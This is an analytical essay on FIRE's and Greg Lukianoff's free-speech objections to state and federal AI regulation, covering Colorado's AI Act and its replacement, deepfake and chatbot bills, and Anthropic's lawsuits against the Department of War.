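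Federal law lets a rejected applicant sue, but she sees only her own refusal and the reasons for it. She would need data on many other applicants to find a pattern. Regulators long interpreted the federal act to cover unintentional disparities as well as deliberate discrimination. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal term for practices that appear neutral but hurt one group more than others.

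The order weakens Lukianoff's claim that existing law is enough. The joint statements he relied on came from agency leaders under President Biden, who wanted to bring such cases. Existing law still covers a lender who deliberately uses AI to discriminate, but it is much less certain to cover the accidental discrimination in this example.

### How far these laws reach speech

The library comparison does not fit the bank very well, because a library has no part in what a reader later does, while the loan model produces the score the bank acts on. There may also be nobody who meant to discriminate. In that case, if the government can act only against intentional discrimination, the applicant in the example has no remedy even though the model's score was unfair to her.

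A refusal to lend is also a business decision, and the First Amendment does not give a bank a right to discriminate just because it communicates the decision in words. Colorado's Act applied to decisions of this kind and did not make a company liable whenever a chatbot gave an offensive answer about race or sex. Lukianoff and Goldstein include "the chatbot that gives you advice" among the systems at risk, but most such advice would fall outside the Act unless it became a substantial factor in a covered decision.

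The claim about lying is also too broad. If moving often does little to predict whether someone will repay, the bank can remove that factor and have a fairer model that is just as accurate. The case is harder when a factor predicts repayment well but also excludes more people of one race, because removing it could make the model less accurate. Disparate-impact law generally accounts for this by allowing a practice that serves a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve it as well. Reasonable care against foreseeable risks is also a lower standard than the duty Lukianoff and Goldstein describe, which is to anticipate "every conceivable disparate impact."

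His argument is strongest for developers of general-purpose models. A company may sell the same model to a bank, a school and a newspaper without knowing in detail how each will use it. If it changes the model to reduce its legal risk from lending, the newspaper's reporters also get the changed version. The size of this effect is uncertain, since a developer could instead forbid customers to use the model for loans, or build a separate version for lenders. Lukianoff gives no evidence that any developer changed a model because of Colorado's Act, which never took effect.

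xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar claim when it sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. Its complaint said the Act forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The argument depends partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts have only begun to consider.

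### The case for the laws

Supporters of state laws want companies to find discrimination before it harms someone. The Colorado magazine Yellow Scene gave the example of a loan denial. Under the 2024 Act, the lender needed internal processes to catch discriminatory patterns before they reached consumers. If the lender only has to explain its use of AI after a refusal, the burden shifts to the applicant. This is a good answer to Lukianoff's preference for punishing discrimination when it occurs, because applicants cannot complain about a pattern they do not know exists.

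There is also evidence that the problem is real. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, called bias and discrimination perhaps the most widely documented risk that AI poses to fundamental rights, and noted that the harm can be serious even when it is unintended. They were writing for the European Commission about AI in general. xAI complained that Colorado's legislature had made no findings that algorithmic discrimination occurred, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). A legislature can have good reason to act without such findings, but they would have made the need for this law easier to judge.

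Defenders also think Colorado did too little. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, criticizes the state's newer law for its exemptions and for not letting individuals sue. The 2024 Act didn't let them sue either. Developers therefore have less reason to fear a flood of lawsuits, but consumers depend on one elected official to enforce the law.

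### The 17 percent estimate

In the spring 2025 essay, Lukianoff and his co-authors write that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated that the European Union's AI Act could add as much as 17 percent to any corporate spending on AI, and would more normally add 5 to 15 percent. They treat this as a guide to the cost of the American bills, which they consider similar.

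The 17 percent figure does come from the study by Renda and colleagues, which CEPS led. But in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the researchers had already objected to another think tank's use of the figure for all AI spending. The figure applies only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that meet none of the requirements in their ordinary practice. The range of 5 to 15 percent is the share of AI systems that the European Commission expected to be high-risk, not a cost.

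CEPS assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. If those systems account for a tenth of AI spending, even the full 17 percent adds only 1.7 percent to the total. A small company can still face a large bill, since CEPS estimated that a new quality-management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain.

The CEPS estimate does not support the figures in the essay by Lukianoff and his co-authors, and it covers European requirements that differ from Colorado's. They are right that it predates ChatGPT. The total cost could be higher than CEPS expected if businesses now use general models for many more high-risk decisions, but that calls for a new estimate.

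### Catastrophic misuse

Another objection to Lukianoff's position is that decentralization would let many people build and use powerful models, and some of them may use one to develop a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In his testimony, he said decentralized AI offered a better chance of defeating foreign rivals "or even Skynet or Big Brother." Skynet is the AI that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. Lukianoff did not explain how decentralization would stop a small group with a dangerous model.

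His later writing has the same gap. He and Thierer would prosecute fraud and criminal misuse as such. Prosecution works reasonably well for crimes whose victims can recover and whose perpetrators fear prison, but much less well for an attack that kills thousands of people before anyone can make an arrest. Lukianoff and Goldstein say they do not share the fear that machines are becoming smarter than people, and warn instead about teaching such machines to distort the truth.

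American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025), a conservative case for regulating AI, suggests that warnings of an AI catastrophe had trouble winning political support because they reminded people of climate activism and films about robots running amok. Lukianoff's references to Skynet rely on the same associations. His comparison with the printing press is more serious, since he and his co-authors admit that the press contributed to witch trials and two centuries of religious war before its benefits became clear. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI could reasonably reply that society might not recover from AI's early damage.

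This weakness does not much strengthen the case for Colorado's Act, because the Act dealt with unfair decisions and would have done little to prevent a biological attack. It matters more for rules on the most capable models, where Lukianoff needs to defend his preference for decentralization better than he has.

### Preemption and the end of the Colorado AI Act

Lukianoff, Thierer and Ball wanted Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws that interfere with interstate commerce and speech, but to leave some matters, such as education and law enforcement, to the states. As a weaker alternative, they proposed a moratorium on new state and federal AI rules to give companies time to experiment. Lukianoff and Goldstein later argued that differing state laws could lead companies to withdraw services from some states, and that losing access to insurance or banking would be worse than losing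 access to a website.

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, shortened it to five years and then dropped it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported the ten-year moratorium, but 40 attorneys general opposed it, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, according to EPIC. A national rule would spare companies from conflicting state requirements. But if Congress blocked the states without passing protections itself, people would have to rely on the existing laws whose limits the bank example shows. Preemption also concentrates power over AI in Washington, a result at odds with Lukianoff's fear that a few officials will decide what AI may say.

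Without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In the order, LexBlog reports, he accused Colorado's Act of pushing AI systems to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects, which is much the same complaint as Lukianoff and Goldstein's. The department moved to join xAI's suit on April 24, 2026. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, the department argued that the Act's disclosure rules compelled speech and that its discrimination rules forced companies to take race and sex into account.

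Weiser agreed the same day to pause enforcement. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved the agreement, which protects companies from penalties for violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains. The order only approved the parties' agreement, so it did not decide whether the Act was constitutional.

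Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before the 2024 Act could take effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. They say the law's focus shifted from preventing discrimination to disclosing the use of automated decisions. From January 1, 2027, the bank in the example must tell applicants that it uses an automated decision system. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, if the bank refuses a loan, it must explain the system's role in plain language and tell the applicant how to correct inaccurate personal data.

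The applicant can also ask for a meaningful human review. If a system leads to discrimination that violates state law, the developer and the bank share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the bank used the system as intended. These details come from a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The new law therefore drops much of what Lukianoff opposed and partly addresses his complaint that Colorado held developers responsible for other people's decisions. The remaining duties are mostly factual disclosures, which a company could still challenge as compelled speech, but with less chance of success.

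Colorado was still writing the detailed rules in the fall of 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC reported after the October 26 hearing that consumer groups wanted stronger rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was still pending that month. The April agreement lets xAI wait to file its full request for an injunction until Colorado adopts final rules.

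## What FIRE has done about AI

Colorado's Act was one of around 700 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2024, and in 2025 they had introduced nearly 900 by March, according to FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be*. FIRE regularly works on these bills, and John Coleman, its legislative counsel for AI and free expression, testifies and writes about them. FIRE also funds AI projects that it thinks will help people reason, and it has supported the AI company Anthropic in court against the Trump administration.

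### The position FIRE takes to legislatures

In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, Coleman (2026) told a committee of the Kentucky legislature on January 12 that AI is a tool for communicating and finding information, and that the First Amendment therefore protects people who build or use it for those purposes. He thought four kinds of law would be hard to defend in court: those that limit who may use an AI system or which lawful things a general-purpose chatbot may say, those that ban the use of AI to make protected expression, those that force users to identify themselves, and those that require labels and warnings on AI-generated content.

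These arguments rest on existing constitutional law. Besides the rule against compelled speech, the Supreme Court has long recognized rights to receive information and to speak anonymously. Federal courts in Ohio and Arkansas have blocked state laws that imposed age checks or disclosures on social media, and Coleman expected courts to block similar AI laws. He also asked Kentucky to revise a 2025 AI law because he thought its disclosure and assessment rules could burden political speech.

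Like Lukianoff, FIRE prefers to rely on existing law to deal with fraud, forgery, defamation and discrimination involving AI. In a statement at the start of the 2025 legislative sessions, FIRE (2025) argued that the person who breaks the law should be liable, not the tool. Where a law has a gap, FIRE prefers a narrow fix, and it cites as an example a Utah statute that bars companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI made the unlawful statement.

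### Deepfakes and labels

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of someone saying or doing something that never happened. A failed North Dakota bill would have made it a misdemeanor to create or share one without the consent of the person shown, whether or not it did harm. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* compared this to making a painter get permission from everybody in a realistic picture of a busy park.

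Bills on election deepfakes are usually narrower. A Vermont bill covered AI-made content about a candidate if the person sharing it knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. FIRE objected that someone who reposted a popular meme could face a lawsuit from the candidate and a substantial fine from the state. The First Amendment has no general exception for false speech, so a state law that restricts false political content has to pass strict scrutiny.

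Courts have mostly agreed with FIRE so far. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a satirist who makes AI parodies of politicians challenged a California law against "materially deceptive" election content. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and made the injunction permanent in 2025. Coleman acknowledged to the Kentucky committee that the decision does not bind other states.

FIRE's practical alternative is weaker than its constitutional argument. A candidate can sue for defamation over a fake video, but if it appears three days before an election, the verdict will come too late to affect the vote. In 2025, FIRE responded that open debate corrects deception better than any law and that AI-generated media had not materially affected any US election. That is a fair reason to doubt that states need these laws yet, but it does not help a candidate who has no time to reply.

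Mandatory labels raise a different problem because they also apply to honest users. A Washington State bill would have required AI providers to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a tool that detects it. FIRE testified against the bill, arguing that the courts' leniency toward factual business disclosures cannot extend to nearly all AI-made media regardless of subject. It also feared that labels would make honest work look suspicious and unlabeled fakes more believable, since people would assume unlabeled media was real.

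The worry about unlabeled fakes is plausible, though FIRE offers no evidence for it. Its claim about compelled speech is stronger for a visible disclaimer on a campaign video than for a hidden marker, which leaves the message unchanged. FIRE doesn't distinguish between the two and treats even required metadata as compelled speech.

### Chatbot companions and the GUARD Act

By 2026 many bills concerned chatbots, especially "companions" designed for personal conversation. Some would require every chatbot to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and others would prohibit training a chatbot to provide "emotional support." FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) called this prohibition a direct and "amorphous" regulation of tone and content. The criticism is reasonable, because it is hard to distinguish sympathy from emotional support.

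The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act. Coleman criticized it in Blaze Media's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026), just after the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it. The bill would require users to create an account and prove their age, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their holders did so. Chatbots would have to give a federal disclaimer in every interaction. The bill would also ban offering chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of content. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $100,000.

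Coleman's best argument is about anonymity. He asks whether a woman in an abusive relationship would still seek advice from a chatbot if she first had to prove who she was. But the law on age checks became less favorable to FIRE in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. FIRE can reply that a chatbot answers questions about almost everything, so an age check on one blocks far more lawful speech than an age check on a pornographic website.

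Coleman is less convincing on content. He says the bill targets categories of constitutionally protected speech but does not name them. The categories matter because a rule against encouraging a child to commit suicide is much easier to defend than a rule against a political opinion. He also says little about the harm to young users that led to these bills, beyond calling chatbots "Washington's latest political punching bag."

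### Grants for truth-seeking AI

Lukianoff also wants to influence what developers build. On May 16, 2025, FIRE (2025) and the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that supports technologists interested in philosophy, announced $1 million in grants for open-source projects, including computing credits from the company Prime Intellect. Grants are typically between $1,000 and $10,000. Decisions take about three weeks, and winners have 90 days to build a working prototype.

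In the announcement, Lukianoff said that "the principles of free speech must also be translated into code." He argued this at greater length in an article for *Reason* with Brendan McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, and Philipp Koralus, who directs an AI laboratory at Oxford. One principle the grants are meant to build into software is "Mill's Trident," named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill. If an opinion is wrong, open argument can correct it. If it is partly right, argument can supply the missing part, and if it is entirely right, people still need to hear it challenged to understand why they believe it.

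In a June 2026 essay, Lukianoff warned that an AI that enforces elite consensus would not need to ban books, because it could make certain questions harder to ask (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI links, 6/21/2026*). He wanted AI "that helps us figure out when we're wrong." The essay develops the idea from his 2024 testimony that knowledge grows as people remove falsehoods.

Kling replied that nobody needs AI to see how badly universities are behaving. Gibb objected in *Lukianoff's Blind Spot* that Lukianoff wants to check research from federally subsidized universities but never questions the subsidy. Gibb's comparison of the funding to an official religion is a poor account of existing law, but he has a practical point that a tool that finds errors in published studies does nothing about the incentives that produced them. An AI can also misjudge who is wrong. Lukianoff's preference for many competing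 models helps with this only if the models make different mistakes.

The first cohort had 27 projects, according to Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. One compares different models' answers to detect censorship, and another measures models' political leanings. Each project received no more than $10,000, so the cohort cost at most $270,000. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 24 more people, some of whom seem to have received money from a separate general fund. Cosmos Institute's most recent list has 33 truth-seeking projects.

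In the second cohort, Paul de Font-Reaulx and two colleagues proposed DeliberationBench, which assesses AI persuasion by comparing it with discussion among a diverse group of people. De Font-Reaulx has since co-founded Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and the Cosmos Institute says his grant work inspired it. Cheng-Wei Hu, also in the second cohort, received a grant for Thought Refractor, which turns written arguments into diagrams and interactive simulations. Hu's learning app, Wondering, later reached number two on Product Hunt, a website where users vote for new products.

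These are respectable results for such small grants, but a new organization and a popular app do not show that anyone has become better at finding their own mistakes. (Human)RationalityBench, a project in the latest cohort, is supposed to provide the kind of evidence the program needs by measuring whether AI improves or damages the way people form beliefs.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

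FIRE's largest AI case concerns Anthropic, which supplied a version of its Claude model to the Defense Department (called the Department of War by the Trump administration). Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it believed that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

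On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would use emergency powers to compel its services or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

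Anthropic filed its main case in a federal court in California. It also sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, because only that court could review one of the two designations, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. FIRE filed amicus briefs in both courts with the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organizations. According to EFF, they argued in March that the government may not force a private company to rewrite its code for the government's purposes.

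The June version, FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), makes two arguments. One is that Claude's design is expression. People at Anthropic chose the data and values they trained into the model, and those choices determine what it will say or refuse to say. The groups compared this to a newspaper editor's choices and argued that a demand to remove the safeguards would therefore be compelled speech. They quoted a March 3 essay by Lukianoff, which described Claude as a system that "sits in the middle of human inquiry."

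The groups' other argument is that the department retaliated against Anthropic. Even if it could lawfully have dropped the company as a supplier, they argued, it could not punish the company for its opinions. As evidence, they cited Hegseth's accusation of "corporate virtue-signaling" and his promise of a "more patriotic" service, along with Trump's description of Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY."

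The brief is good evidence that FIRE opposes political pressure on AI from the right as well as the left. In 2025, FIRE had also criticized the Republican sponsor of the Texas AI bill for proposing to ban AI systems that intentionally discriminate against political viewpoints. Many conservatives would welcome such a rule, but FIRE pointed out that the Supreme Court had already cast doubt on similar state laws for social media. The argument against a "patriotic" test has less force against Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI," which sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy, because the government has much more freedom to choose suppliers than to punish a company it has rejected.

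### Opposite rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27, 2026. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

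The department argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, but Lin did not believe this. Anthropic had kept its two restrictions the whole time the department was giving it a top-secret clearance and praising its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the official memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that the wider punishment was illegal. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

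On September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

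The rulings concern separate designations under different statutes, so the second did not overturn the first. But the courts differed sharply on how far judges should trust the military. Lin examined the department's reasons and found them false or trivial. The appeals court, in refusing to suspend the designation before it in April, contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The September decision is a serious loss for FIRE because it gives officials who want to punish a company for its views an incentive to call it a security risk.

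On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed pro-government rulings.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

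Lin based her decision on Anthropic's public statements, which are plainly speech. As EFF (2026) noted, she left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are also protected. FIRE's broader argument about Claude's design therefore remains undecided in this case.

The facts do not fit that argument well. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Hegseth could have had his "all lawful uses" clause without any change to the model's training. A rule about what a customer may do with a product is also further from speech than a rule about what the product says. FIRE replies in its brief that the restrictions reinforce the values Anthropic built into Claude. That may be true, but a manufacturer may also refuse to sell weapons because of its values, and that alone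 does not make the refusal speech.

The case for protection is stronger when a chatbot answers a person's question. FIRE's brief cites a 2025 appeals decision that compared algorithms following "human editorial directions" to traditional media. Other judges have been more cautious. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

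Nobody at the company chooses the particular sentence a chatbot produces. Coleman emphasized in his criticism of the GUARD Act that developers cannot perfectly predict or control every output. This weakens the comparison to a newspaper editor, who can read an article before printing it. FIRE's argument from users' rights is stronger, because people may have a right to receive information even if no human wrote it. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing abortion or gun rights would restrict what citizens can learn, whoever counts as the speaker.

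Protecting AI output as speech would not make AI companies immune from liability for defamation or fraud. But FIRE's rule that liability belongs to the wrongdoer and not the tool works best when a person uses AI to harm someone else. If a chatbot encourages its user to commit suicide, the user is the victim and the only other party is the company. FIRE would then have to decide whether the company is responsible for those words as their speaker, or whether the words are output the company could not have predicted.
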